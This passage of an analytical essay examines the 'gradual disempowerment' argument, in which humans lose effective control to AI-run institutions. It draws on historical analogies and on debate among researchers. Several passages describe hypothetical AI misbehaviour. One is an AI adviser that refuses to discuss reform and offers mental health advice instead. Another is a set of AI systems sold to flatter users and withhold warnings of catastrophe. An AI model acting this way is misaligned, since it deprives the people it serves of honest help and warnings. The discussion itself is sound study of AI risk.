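Suppose the insurer's directors keep their rule anyway. Customers compare prices, and a fifth of them leave within two years. Shareholders elect a new board, which ends the reviews. If the shareholders had been more patient, the rival might have bought the company or taken the rest of its customers. In each case a person still has the formal authority to require reviews, but nobody can use it for long.

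Kulveit and colleagues argue for premise 4 by reasoning about incentives, and their argument is weakest where competition is weak. A monopoly water company or a rich state without serious enemies could bear a cost like the insurer's for decades. Critics also doubt that powerful people would let competitive pressure make them irrelevant.

A few years later the new directors wonder whether refusals have become too harsh, and they ask the company's AI system, which managers set up to keep the company solvent, obey the law and win customers. It truthfully reports that the refusals are lawful, that complaints have fallen and that bringing back the reviews would lose the company a tenth of its business. The audit committee cannot read two million decisions, so it uses a second AI system to check the first against the same three standards. Both systems have been honest and followed their instructions,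 but nobody has told either of them to find out whether the company treats people decently.

One of the authors explained premise 5 in the online discussion, arguing that AI is developed and deployed mostly by institutions, which try to preserve themselves and are less aligned with people than they seem. The author thought human staff already serve institutions in this way. Chief executives and prime ministers, for example, often serve the institution they nominally lead and receive some of its power, status and money in return. The author then imagined someone asking an AI system how to escape gradual disempowerment. The system replies that the government needs massive reform, but that it cannot advise on anything that might destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

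The paper also claims that AI will follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, an insurer can save money by delaying payment, because some claimants give up. A human handler might be ashamed to exploit this, but an AI system instructed to reduce costs could discover the tactic within days and use it on every claimant.

None of this shows that institutions must ultimately decide what their AI systems serve. The directors could buy an adviser that answered only to them, and critics expect people in their position to do so. Premise 5 is a prediction about who will write the instructions, and better alignment would not settle who that will be.

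### Premise 6: repairs that move the problem

As a last resort, the directors ask the ministry to require every insurer to review refusals by hand, so that none would lose customers by doing so. Their competitors use the profits from automation to campaign against the rule. The ministry's forecasting system predicts that insurers will move abroad under the rule. The public has grown used to payment within a minute and does not want to wait two days.

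Kulveit and colleagues describe a cycle they call mutual reinforcement, in which companies that gain from replacing people also gain from persuading governments and the public to allow it, and use their growing wealth to do so. The resulting laws and attitudes then make them wealthier still. Their methods of influence work equally well whether or not the result is good for people. A campaign donation buys the same advertising whether a person or an automated fund decided to make it, and a threat to move abroad worries officials even if the company employs nobody.

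Fixing one institution can also shift the burden to another. If wages collapse and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend heavily on a state that needs them less than before. If they rely on an alert and independent public to hold the state accountable, that safeguard depends on a culture that AI systems increasingly produce.

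thezvi finds practical faults in the repairs that the paper suggests. A tax on AI revenue would have to separate what machines earn from what people earn, although a person acting on a machine's instructions could pass as the earner. Mandatory human oversight might achieve little if the overseers could not follow the decisions and knew that they would probably lose their jobs if they slowed things down.

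Yet channels that are indifferent to human values can also be used to correct problems. Mass unemployment would anger voters, who could elect a government that regulated the companies responsible. A commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI. The commenter also asked for one simple scenario, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and no human ended up with power. Without one, rule by shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians seemed to the commenter a more natural ending.

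Premise 6 therefore depends on the economy, the state and the culture failing at about the same time. The feedback between them is a reason to expect that, but the paper does not answer the empirical question of how strong the feedback would be. The reasoning better supports the claim that repairs would become harder the longer people waited, and "cannot repair" is too strong for this evidence.

Cowen expects "checks and balances forever". He thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude much, just as rich people in different countries rarely do. thezvi replies that the disempowerment argument doesn't require collusion, and that checks and balances among humans do little for monkeys. Rivalry between powerful parties protects a third party only if one of the rivals needs or cares about that party. But the comparison with monkeys assumes that people have already lost their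 power. Voters and owners are powerful today, and Cowen could reply that they would use that power to keep it.

At the end of the example, nine directors still meet every quarter, and a majority of them could bring back the reviews in an afternoon. Nobody proposes it because they know what happened to the board that insisted on reviews. Their authority over reviews is only nominal, although they can still choose the dividend, the chief executive and the charities the company supports. The argument's full conclusion requires them to lose those choices too, and most other people in authority to lose theirs.

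### Sahoo's model of policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes another way, besides competition, for authority to lose its effect. It starts from the tendency of governments to attend to visible crises and neglect less visible dangers. It assumes a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work.

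AI systems that choose which information people see promote whatever attracts the most attention. Governments respond by moving money and staff from prevention to emergencies, and experts in long-term problems leave or take on crisis work. Because human deliberation looks slow, officials delegate more to AI systems, and with less practice they become less able to challenge the systems' recommendations. The systems still optimise for values that people set years earlier. Citizens still vote and legislatures still pass budgets, but optimisation processes now make the important decisions, whether or not people take part.

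The loss of skill through disuse is a useful addition to the argument. If the insurer's rivals disappeared, its directors could afford human reviews again, but they might no longer employ anyone who knew how to assess a claim. Sahoo also warns that formal complaints procedures could make matters worse by reassuring the public even if AI systems judged the complaints and rejected nearly all of them.

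The paper expresses this decline in an equation for C, the human capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions that people delegate, and U is 1 if their skills go unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss from full delegation, at 0.08, and α, the annual loss from disuse, at 0.09. If people delegate everything and never practise, they keep 83 per cent of their capacity each year. They lose half of it in less than four years and have about 6 per cent left after fifteen. In a second equation, delegation rises as capacity falls.

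With these settings, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall below the level at which rebuilding it is still feasible. Faster rates of loss shorten this to 8 to 12 years, and slower ones lengthen it to 40 to 50. Capacity falls below that level in all three cases, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the result is robust. But the equation has no term for training, hiring or relearning, so capacity can only stay level or fall. That omission largely explains the decline at every setting. The rates come mostly from research on other subjects, such as outsourced manufacturing, privatised prisons and the fading of unpractised skills.

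Sahoo also uses US federal budgets as a historical check. Spending classed as prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. The paper gives these amounts as about 86 per cent and 52 per cent of total federal spending. That cannot be right, because it implies a total budget of about $175 billion, and the United States spends trillions. The percentages may be shares of only the two categories that the paper compares, prevention and emergencies.

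Even if the percentages were correct, the series would not measure AI's effect. Most of it comes from years before governments had AI systems capable of advising on a budget, and political choices could explain the same fall. Sahoo acknowledges that one country over one period is limited evidence and that the rates are uncertain. The paper makes its argument in mathematical form and provides no evidence that AI has moved power away from voters.

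Sahoo recommends constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and compulsory human deliberation on the most important decisions, and accepts that both would be inefficient. These measures would keep officials practised at making decisions, but maintaining human control this way would make the state less efficient every year. If premise 4 is correct, the state would gradually fall behind unless its rivals adopted the same measures or the loss of efficiency was small enough to bear.

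## What monarchs and oil-funded states show about authority kept in name

The insurer is an invented case, but supporters of the argument also cite kings as real people who kept a formal power after they could no longer use it. Duvenaud discussed them with Wiblin, along with the English landowners who missed out on most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He asked how a monarch who began by owning everything could end up as a figurehead with "very little room to manoeuvre".

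Kulveit used the comparison against Davidson, who had written in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the humans with formal power over the state would keep their power. In the comments, Kulveit asked why formal power should keep translating into real power, and pointed to how much British officials do in the King's name. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), whose predecessors collected customs from about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say over what those bodies collected and could spend the proceeds. Charles III has almost no say, although HMRC still has his title in its name.

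He was responding to the hope that people could live on AI profits through shares or taxes. Somebody could collect an income in humanity's name for centuries while humanity had little say in the amount or how it was spent.

HMRC shows that authority can remain in a monarch's name long after the monarch has lost control. It is less helpful on Davidson's question of how all humans, including those at the top, could lose power, because ministers and members of parliament wanted the king's control over taxes, took it and still use it. Power moved from one group of people to another.

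### How kings lost their power

One commenter in the thread objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament, and his subjects rebelled and beheaded him. His son recovered the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II defied Parliament again and lost the crown to a successor who gave up most royal powers. The British crown then lost its American colonies over unpopular taxes, and in France Louis XVI resisted his Assembly and was guillotined. After that, the commenter wrote, Parliament could simply request whatever powers remained, and sensible kings agreed in order to keep their titles, castles and lives. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be machines seizing several countries by force and the other countries then surrendering without a fight, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

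The objection is convincing about the 17th and 18th centuries, but the later decline of royal power was quieter. In 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government, as he was legally entitled to. The new prime minister he chose could not win a majority at the next election, and Melbourne was back within five months. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. Nobody rebelled in 1834, but fear may still have played a part, because the country had come close to serious unrest over electoral reform only two years earlier.

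Kings also traded powers away for money, usually to fight wars. Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. This resembles the premise that leaders who resist competitive pressure lose their positions, since a king who refused to share power could not afford an army. But kings had to share power because they depended on taxpayers for money. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to make rulers depend less on taxpayers, in which case the same rivalry between states could return power to rulers.

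The commenter who stressed bloodshed thought persuasion was a closer parallel, though a less important cause. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them came to believe sincerely that the people should have more power. AI systems that wrote the most engaging material could talk humans into giving up power in the same way. But the commenter doubted that they would succeed. The court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty, whereas AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups on the side of humans paid for only 1 per cent of the systems producing content, their output might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and human readers would probably like its message better. This assumes that extra spending soon stops making content more persuasive, which nobody has shown.

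Another commenter argued that kings lost power because they stopped being useful. A medieval king had complete power in theory, but wealthy lords could remove him if he became unpopular enough. They kept him because he settled disputes and established a hierarchy among them with relatively little bloodshed. When kings later acquired something like the power they had always claimed, the lords lost their reason for having one.

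This reverses Kulveit's example. The medieval king's formal authority was secure while he had little effective authority, and it came under threat when he gained more. It also suggests that people keep authority of any kind only while those who could remove them still have some use for them. This condition is close to the paper's own claim about being needed, but it leaves open whether human owners or ministers could be useful to each other as referees long after they stopped being useful as workers.

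### Belgium and Luxembourg

A better test of a nominal power is what happens when its holder tries to use it. In March 1990 the Belgian parliament passed a law permitting abortion in some circumstances. Belgian laws need the king's signature, and King Baudouin, a devout Catholic, told the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that he could not sign in good conscience. He did not want to block parliament, so he asked the government to find a way for the law to take effect without his signature.

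The ministers used an article of the constitution intended for a king who was physically unable to rule. They declared Baudouin unable to reign, took over his powers collectively, as the article allowed, and signed the law themselves. Parliament then voted to restore him, with nobody voting against. The episode lasted about two days.

Luxembourg went further, removing the Grand Duke's formal authority to approve laws after he tried to use it. In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri said that he would not approve a law permitting euthanasia. The constitution then required him to approve laws as well as proclaim them. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also disliked the law, but he proposed removing the Grand Duke's right of approval, and Henri accepted this. Parliament amended the constitution so that no later Grand Duke can refuse as Henri did, and the euthanasia law came into force in 2009.

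### Australia and Spain

In Australia the governor-general exercises the monarch's powers, nearly always on the prime minister's advice. In October 1975 the opposition used its votes in the Senate to delay the budget, hoping to force an early election. The prime minister, Gough Whitlam, still had a majority in the House of Representatives and refused to call an election, although the government was running out of money.

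On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon. The House passed a motion of no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved both chambers without acting on it. Civil servants took their instructions from Fraser. Whitlam was furious, but he left office and contested the December election, which he lost heavily.

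On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards stormed the lower house of Spain's parliament and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. Some of the plotters claimed to be acting for King Juan Carlos.

The 1978 constitution made the king commander-in-chief, but his official acts normally needed a minister's signature, and the ministers were being held captive in the chamber. Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders to say he opposed the coup. Shortly after one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the military authorities to defend the constitutional order. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered the next day.

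### Why people obeyed some orders and not others

Before each crisis, it would have been hard to tell whether the king still had effective authority. Baudouin and Juan Carlos both spent most of their time signing what ministers gave them. The difference in their authority became visible only when each king broke from that routine, and it depended mostly on how other people responded.

Kerr needed Fraser to take the job, senators to pass the budget and officials to treat Fraser as prime minister, and all of them cooperated. Juan Carlos needed generals to keep their troops in barracks. Baudouin and Henri needed politicians to accept that a bill could not become law without the monarch's signature. The politicians instead found another route, which they could do because ministers and parliament already controlled everything except the signature.

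The other people in power were also divided in Australia and Spain. Australia's two elected chambers were deadlocked, and the Spanish army was unsure which side to take. Someone with a recognised right to settle the matter could therefore decide the outcome, much as a medieval king did among quarrelling lords. The Belgian and Luxembourg governments were not divided in this way. Even Juncker, who disliked the euthanasia law, thought parliament's decision should stand.

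Kerr and Juan Carlos may simply have joined the side that was going to win. Australian voters endorsed Fraser a month later, and most Spanish politicians opposed the coup. But the outcome of the Spanish coup depended on how a few generals behaved within a few hours, and many of them felt bound to the king personally because Franco had chosen him as his successor. It is reasonable to think the king's order mattered, although we cannot tell from four episodes how often such an order would work.

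The four cases also leave out the part of the argument about competition. Belgium did not lose markets or territory to a rival because its king hesitated for two days, and Kerr's decision did not have to cover its costs every year. Of the tests of effective authority set out earlier, these episodes mainly show whether others carry out an instruction, and they provide very little evidence about whether an institution could survive the results.

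These cases do suggest that a power nobody has used for decades may still be worth keeping. In a ministry or an army run by AI, that would depend on which orders the systems accept as valid. Engineers could build military systems that obeyed the lawful commander more reliably than Milans del Bosch did, and Davidson would expect aligned AI to make this possible. They could also build systems that followed the institution's usual procedures and treated an unusual order from its head as an error, much as the Belgian cabinet treated Baudouin's refusal as an inability to reign.

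### States that live on oil

The example of kings concerns people in high office. To support the claim that institutions treat ordinary people well because they need them, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. They argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep elites and soldiers loyal. They contrast these states with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats who needed an educated workforce invested in schools and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

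A commenter who wanted more evidence from Kulveit and colleagues said the paper did offer some in places, including on rentier states. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether oil weakens democracy, which political scientists have debated for more than twenty years.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) is the best-known early test. Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a state's dependence on oil exports predicted how democratic it was five years later. He allowed for its income, previous level of democracy, Muslim population share and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. States that relied more on oil were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Other mineral wealth had a similar effect.

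Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and spending high, which reduced the demand for a say in government. They could also pay for larger security forces. And oil could make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that had helped people in other countries to organise. "Gradual Disempowerment" uses the tax explanation most, but the security explanation may be more relevant to AI, since machines could do the policing as well as supply the revenue.

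In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed the result. They mainly objected that comparing oil states with other states confuses the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between the two groups. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before anyone found oil there. They therefore used data on 168 countries, going back as far as 1800, to test whether each country became less democratic as its resource income grew. They also compared resource-rich countries with neighbours that lacked resources, to estimate what might have happened without the oil. They found no general tendency towards authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests more resource income went with more democracy.

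Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that such a long series mixes two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from the oil they pumped. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to keep the profit themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and let the effect of oil differ between the periods, they found that oil did hold back democracy from about 1980. This makes sense of both earlier results, because oil money that goes to a company in London or New York does not make a government less dependent on its citizens. But the evidence for the harmful effect comes from a few decades in which many other things changed.

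*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, by Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015), complicates the explanation. The paper distinguishes two ways a dictatorship can end, by giving way to democracy or by losing power to another group of autocrats. Within countries, more oil income mainly protected dictatorships against rival autocrats. It also went with higher military spending, which suggests the money discouraged coups. Dictators may have used the money more to protect themselves from their own generals than from taxpayers who wanted to vote.

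These studies are fair evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power, at least since governments began to collect most of the profits. They are much weaker evidence that a state will take away its citizens' existing rights once it stops needing their taxes. Norway was an established democracy when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969, and it remains one. Its experience is more relevant than Saudi Arabia's to countries where people can already vote, although one well-governed country cannot show that others would do as well.

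Another problem is that the studies' democracy scores depend largely on formal arrangements, such as competitive elections and legal limits on the executive. If elections continued but gradually stopped influencing policy, as the gradual disempowerment argument predicts, a country could keep a high score for a long time. The studies are therefore better at detecting the loss of formal authority than the loss of its effect.

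Kuwait comes closer to the situation in the argument, because its citizens have elected a parliament since the 1960s while oil has funded the state. Its emirs suspended that parliament in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Kuwaiti voters lost their power because rulers deliberately took it away, and those rulers would have had little reason to do so if parliament had been unable to obstruct them.

The Gulf's ruling families are also a problem for anyone who uses rentier states to predict that all humans will lose power. A Saudi king has great formal authority and uses it. Oil freed him from depending on taxpayers and left him in charge. This is an example of power concentration, which Davidson considers the more likely outcome.

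The treatment of workers in the Gulf does not fit the paper's claim neatly either. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work in private companies. Citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, receive secure government jobs, free health care and generous subsidies. The foreign workers have far fewer rights, even though the economy would stop without them, because an employer can replace any one of them and send him home. Being needed as a group evidently protects people only if they can organise or are hard to replace. The citizens' comfort depends on rulers who share their nationality, often have family ties to them, and may fear their anger. An AI-funded state might resemble the Gulf in its first decades, with well-paid citizens who have little say. The Gulf monarchies have not yet tested whether the payments would continue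 under leaders who no longer feared the recipients or felt close to them.

### The people who still did the work

A state that lives on oil income instead of taxes still needs soldiers, police and oil workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports and helped to bring down the Shah, who had one of the largest oil incomes in the world. The following February, his army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the government he had left behind fell the same day. A state with automated wells and automated troops would not be vulnerable to strikes by oil workers or to an army that refused to defend it.

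Kulveit and colleagues recognise this limit. They write that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. They add that in every historical case, the system's reliance on humans gave people some influence and meant that it eventually collapsed if it failed to meet their basic needs. In their view, people could therefore fare worse than in these precedents once machines do the work.

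The same fact also weakens the precedents as evidence for the argument. The ministers who bypassed Baudouin faced an election, answered to a parliament, and wanted the law to take effect. In the history of kings and oil states, no institution has bypassed everyone entitled to direct it without some other group of people steering it. For that to happen, AI systems would have to keep an institution on its course after its leaders had tried to change it, with neither the leaders nor any human rival able to stop them.

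## Whether officeholders and owners would lose power too

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to move power between people, much as the Belgian ministers who bypassed their king gained the power he had tried to use. In the online discussion of "Gradual Disempowerment", he argued that if developers solve single-single alignment, and the solution costs little to apply, the people who hold formal power will use it to stay in power. Some of them may take a great deal of power from everyone else, but he saw no plausible way for all of them to lose it.

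Greenblatt accepted that AI systems will do nearly all the work and make most of the decisions, but argued that the people at the top need not lose control as a result. Although he admitted that he had not read the paper closely, Duvenaud welcomed the objection as an obvious one that the paper had not directly addressed.

### Self-interest, advice and representation

Greenblatt's argument requires only that people act in their own interest. Suppose a company's managers propose to put an AI system in charge and have it pursue the company's mission, with nobody able to change its instructions. Shareholders who want to keep their influence will vote against the plan, and they don't need to coordinate to do so. Greenblatt expects people with power to almost always be too shrewd to approve such a plan.

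Officeholders and owners would also have to recognise the threat to their power, which a dull reorganisation plan might hide. Greenblatt expects them to ask an AI system how a proposed arrangement would affect their power, and to choose something else if the honest answer is that nobody would have any. He accepts that institutions may delude many people, but does not believe they would delude the people who run them before any of those people thought to ask.

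An owner could also have an AI representative, a system aligned to her alone that reads the proposals, follows the accounts and votes as she would want. Greenblatt (2025) recommends developing such representatives to help people manage their wealth, plan political strategy and protect their votes as shareholders and citizens. He is warier of using AI to enhance people's abilities in general, because that might speed up the transition and leave less time to prepare for it.

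If some organisations escaped human control, Greenblatt expects everyone else would notice and take them to court. Even if the organisations kept what they had, they would probably hold only part of the world's resources.

Advisers and representatives would help an owner find out what was happening, understand her options and get her instructions carried out, which are three of the four tests of effective authority. They would help much less with the fourth, which is whether she can bear the consequences. Greenblatt acknowledged a version of this gap when he granted that, in principle, everyone could seek power selfishly and do one another so much damage that people as a whole ended up with almost nothing. He knew of no convincing account of how that would happen without misaligned AI, and did not think the paper had given one.

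Greenblatt told another participant that a typical person should not find his view reassuring, and he thought it plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during the transition. But he claimed that the people still in control could easily afford to keep everyone else alive. Feeding the whole population costs about 1 per cent of the world's output, and that share would shrink as output grew.

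The other participant replied that food alone is a low standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's output. In an economy twenty times larger, the same amount would be only 5 per cent of output. The participant added, however, that a country that supported its population might fall behind one that spent the money on power. Most people's standard of living would then depend on the generosity of a few leaders and on how hard those leaders were competing.

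### Leaders who serve their institutions

Kulveit thinks this reply misdescribes the people at the top. In a comment on *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he denied that dozens of people control states and large corporations, since leaders often serve the institution. An oil executive who has risen through a company over thirty years may sincerely want whatever makes the company grow. If she asks an AI adviser how to protect her position, she may get a good plan for protecting the company rather than herself.

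This is a fair description of many careers, but it does not show that people in general have lost control of companies. If an executive decided to wind down a profitable oil business, directors and shareholders would remove her. Her institution limits what she can do largely through other people, each with some power of their own. Kulveit's point counts against Greenblatt only if the institution would still limit its leaders after AI systems had replaced most of those people.

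He tries to show how that could happen by posing a dilemma about whether government AI would serve the state or particular people. He expects resistance to prevent a personal dictatorship, and officials would then rubber-stamp what the state's systems proposed.

As a third possibility, developers could build a budget system that carried out any instruction that had gone through the lawful procedure, whoever was in office. It would carry out a parliament's vote to double spending on schools, but not a finance minister's order to send money to her home town. Permanent civil servants in many countries already work on roughly this principle. The power to direct the system would stay divided among the people who direct the budget now, and the system would serve neither one person nor an abstract state.

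But somebody has to write the procedure into the system and keep it there. Duvenaud imagines a government that deploys an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want the system's constitution, the document that sets out its values, to give weight to world peace, and others want it to put domestic interests first. They compromise on a muddle of directives, and factions then compete to edit it. The system ends up serving the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside it is permanently marginalized.

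Gradual disempowerment differs from a coup because nobody chooses the result, but the power structure that emerges may well have people at its head. Duvenaud conceded that the paper should perhaps have discussed human power grabs. He added that the slower the change, the harder it is to distinguish someone grabbing power from someone growing to avoid being outcompeted, and asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab.

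### Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies

Davidson expects a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a few AI companies to dominate, with dozens of people in control of them. He asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the companies' chief executives would lose their power. He argues that they would want truthful AI systems and could obtain them, and that these systems would warn them in time.

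He also thinks they could agree on a remedy. Their situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but can expect the other to retaliate in later rounds. Cooperation can last under those conditions. Governments can also regulate companies, and AI could help the parties negotiate. If these measures failed, then while AI systems competed for him, a leader could retreat to a bunker or have his brain scanned, and later take charge of whatever they had won.

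Davidson grants that there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power even though developers have solved alignment. After a couple of days' work on the paper, he guesses that they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is only relative, so someone who gave extreme power concentration a 20 per cent chance would give the disempowerment of everyone 2 per cent, which is still a large risk of something irreversible.

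Davidson would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. He argues that people will understand the process better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them respond. Waiting is good advice only if people keep the means to respond throughout the process, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

Much depends on how well very capable negotiators could cooperate. Duvenaud says that the empirical question for him is whether collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party does better by holding out, become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. His example is a group of neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be first to make demands they could not withdraw, forcing the others to give way. A state with a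 less sophisticated diplomat might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it would eventually lose its power under it. Duvenaud is not certain what would happen, but he thinks that if coordination turned out to be difficult, people "might walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

Davidson raised another obstacle while arguing against his own position. One country's AI system could not confirm that another country's system would keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data. The second country would refuse the inspection because the inspecting system might report what it learned to its own government. Each side would want proof about the other's system before allowing an inspection of its own.

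One of Kulveit's co-authors replied to Davidson that cooperation also creates a bargaining problem, since there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains. The co-author could easily imagine leaders losing power. A leader might accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI take over his domain and do as it pleases. As more leaders took such deals, the rest would face pressure to do the same, because a leader who loses in the short term cannot carry out long-term plans.

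Davidson thought this story relied on misaligned AI, since a leader with an aligned system could hand his domain to a successor that represented his interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that people trade the future for the present even with perfect tools, and that more capable tools would let them do it on a larger scale. But the co-author's deeper worry was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition might stop developers from aligning their systems even if they knew how.

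"Solving alignment" can therefore mean finding a method, or finding one cheap enough for everyone to use. Greenblatt assumed that alignment would be cheap, so his argument has little bearing on a world where it is expensive. Davidson doubts that it would stay expensive, because companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. But he allows that alignment might get harder as the systems become more intelligent, which could keep it expensive.

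Davidson is more convincing about a sudden, visible loss. A few dozen informed people who expected to lose their power next year would almost certainly try to prevent it. The hundred-year deal is harder for Davidson to answer, because a leader who takes it may lose nothing he cares about. It is also an odd kind of disempowerment, since the leader has effective authority throughout and uses it to give away control over what happens after him.

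### Advice that people do not want

Davidson and Greenblatt both expect people to listen to good advice. A commenter under *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* agreed that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers today. The commenter recommended a list of examples by AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who calls the pattern "conservation of wisdom".

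Byrnes suggests that an AI system that satisfies people's preferences will not give them wisdom they lack. On the optimistic view he describes, nobody wants a disaster, so people will ask what is going to happen, hear that it is bad, and ask what to do about it. On the pessimistic view, people's preferences conflict. A woman may want to live a long time but also not want to cause trouble, question her religion, or think too hard about a certain subject. An AI system that respects those immediate wishes is still doing what she wants, even if she ends up miserable or dead.

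If Byrnes is right, a bad outcome does not prove that the AI was misaligned, although Greenblatt's side tends to assume it does. Developers could build systems that gave more weight to what people would want after careful thought. But then the wisdom would come from the developers, and a system designed to make its users wiser would be steering them to some extent. It would also need customers, and people who are not yet wise would decide whether to buy it. Byrnes did not settle on either side.

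One participant in the discussion answered that people who ignore good advice lose influence to those who take it. If only 1 per cent of people listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but only once. This argument works for dividing resources but works badly for problems that need nearly everyone's cooperation. For example, a race would continue if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to end it and the other half thought the idea was stupid.

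To the objection that waiting for human decisions is too slow, Greenblatt also replied that he had never proposed that people approve everything, only that the people in charge occasionally ask whether they were about to lose control. The supporter of the paper who raised the objection also predicted that leaders who cared most about immediate political survival would outlast those who worried about the distant future, a problem that fast advice does not help with.

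Davidson's own strongest version of the argument also depends on advice. He assumes that developers know how to make AI systems truthful and aligned, then asks why nobody might use such systems. In his scenario, users prefer a system that flatters them and their political side, so companies sell that. Truthful systems might also embarrass the companies that made them. The companies don't like to admit what they are selling, even internally, so their own owners and employees don't get a truthful system either. States want systems that justify their competitive policies. If a small firm tries to offer a truthful version, the large developers stop supplying that firm. As a result, no AI warns anyone when a catastrophe approaches.

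A few people who care about the truth might still keep honest systems and invest well enough to hold on to their share of the world's wealth. In Davidson's story that share might be below 1 per cent, and everyone else would treat their warnings as attacks. If people voted on how to use the resources of outer space, this minority would lose.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he did not think the risk was large. AI systems have to be truthful wherever customers can check them, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could use an honest model internally even if it sold a flattering one. The scenario also requires nearly all powerful people to deceive themselves at the same time. One head of government with a private, honest adviser would have an enormous advantage over the rest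 and might end up with their power.

In this version, leaders never lose out to competitors for using their authority. They keep the power to change course but don't learn that they need to, so they fail the first test rather than the fourth.

### What owners would receive

Most people will never run a government or an AI company, but many own something, if only a pension. Ownership is a kind of formal authority, since shareholders can vote at company meetings. They also receive part of the profit, and some people who expect AI to replace human labour hope everyone could live on such income.

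Davidson argues that the end of wages would not by itself take money away from humans as a group. If machines do all the work and cannot own anything, all income goes to the people who own capital, though they are a small fraction of humanity. These owners would not need to understand the new economy, because AI systems could invest for them as venture capitalists do now. Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* argues that machines suit owners well because someone who produces a machine can usually own and control it, unlike someone who raises or trains a worker.

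Davidson does not think it would matter much if AI systems earned wages. Companies could produce more AI workers whenever wages rose above the cost of running them, which would push wages back down and leave the workers nothing to save. If they did save, governments could tax their income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. A commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, companies would never grow, since they compete too. In practice some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and keep their advantage for decades, and some AI systems might do the same.

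Taxing AI systems could be difficult. A business can deduct what it spends on production, and the commenter thought an AI system could make its own consumption hard to distinguish from production. If the system buys another data centre, an inspector may be unable to tell whether customers needed it or the system wanted it for itself. Davidson found this worry distinctive and noted that it applies even if AI systems earn no wages. A human owner would then receive whatever profit was left after the system had spent what it wanted.

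Whether officeholders and owners would lose power too depends heavily on whether AI systems could legally own property. One of the paper's authors expected the legal bar on AI ownership to fail before other safeguards. A critic thought no society would grant strong property rights to very productive AI systems until it was confident they were aligned, partly because systems with rights would cost more to use. Both are predictions about future law, and neither side offered much evidence.

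In any case, the money would go to very few people. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched, while reducing society's incentive to care about people. This supports Davidson's expectation that power will become concentrated, but it gives people who own nothing no reason to feel reassured.

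### The landed aristocracy

Others doubt that even the owners would keep their position. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares humanity living on AI profits to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned almost all the capital and controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments, so they were in a perfect position to take it over, but within one or two centuries they were a minor force at best.

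Landowners lost power partly because land, once the main kind of wealth, earned less than factories and railways and could not expand nearly as fast. People who own most of today's companies may be just as poorly prepared for an economy in which the valuable assets are computing power or artificial minds.

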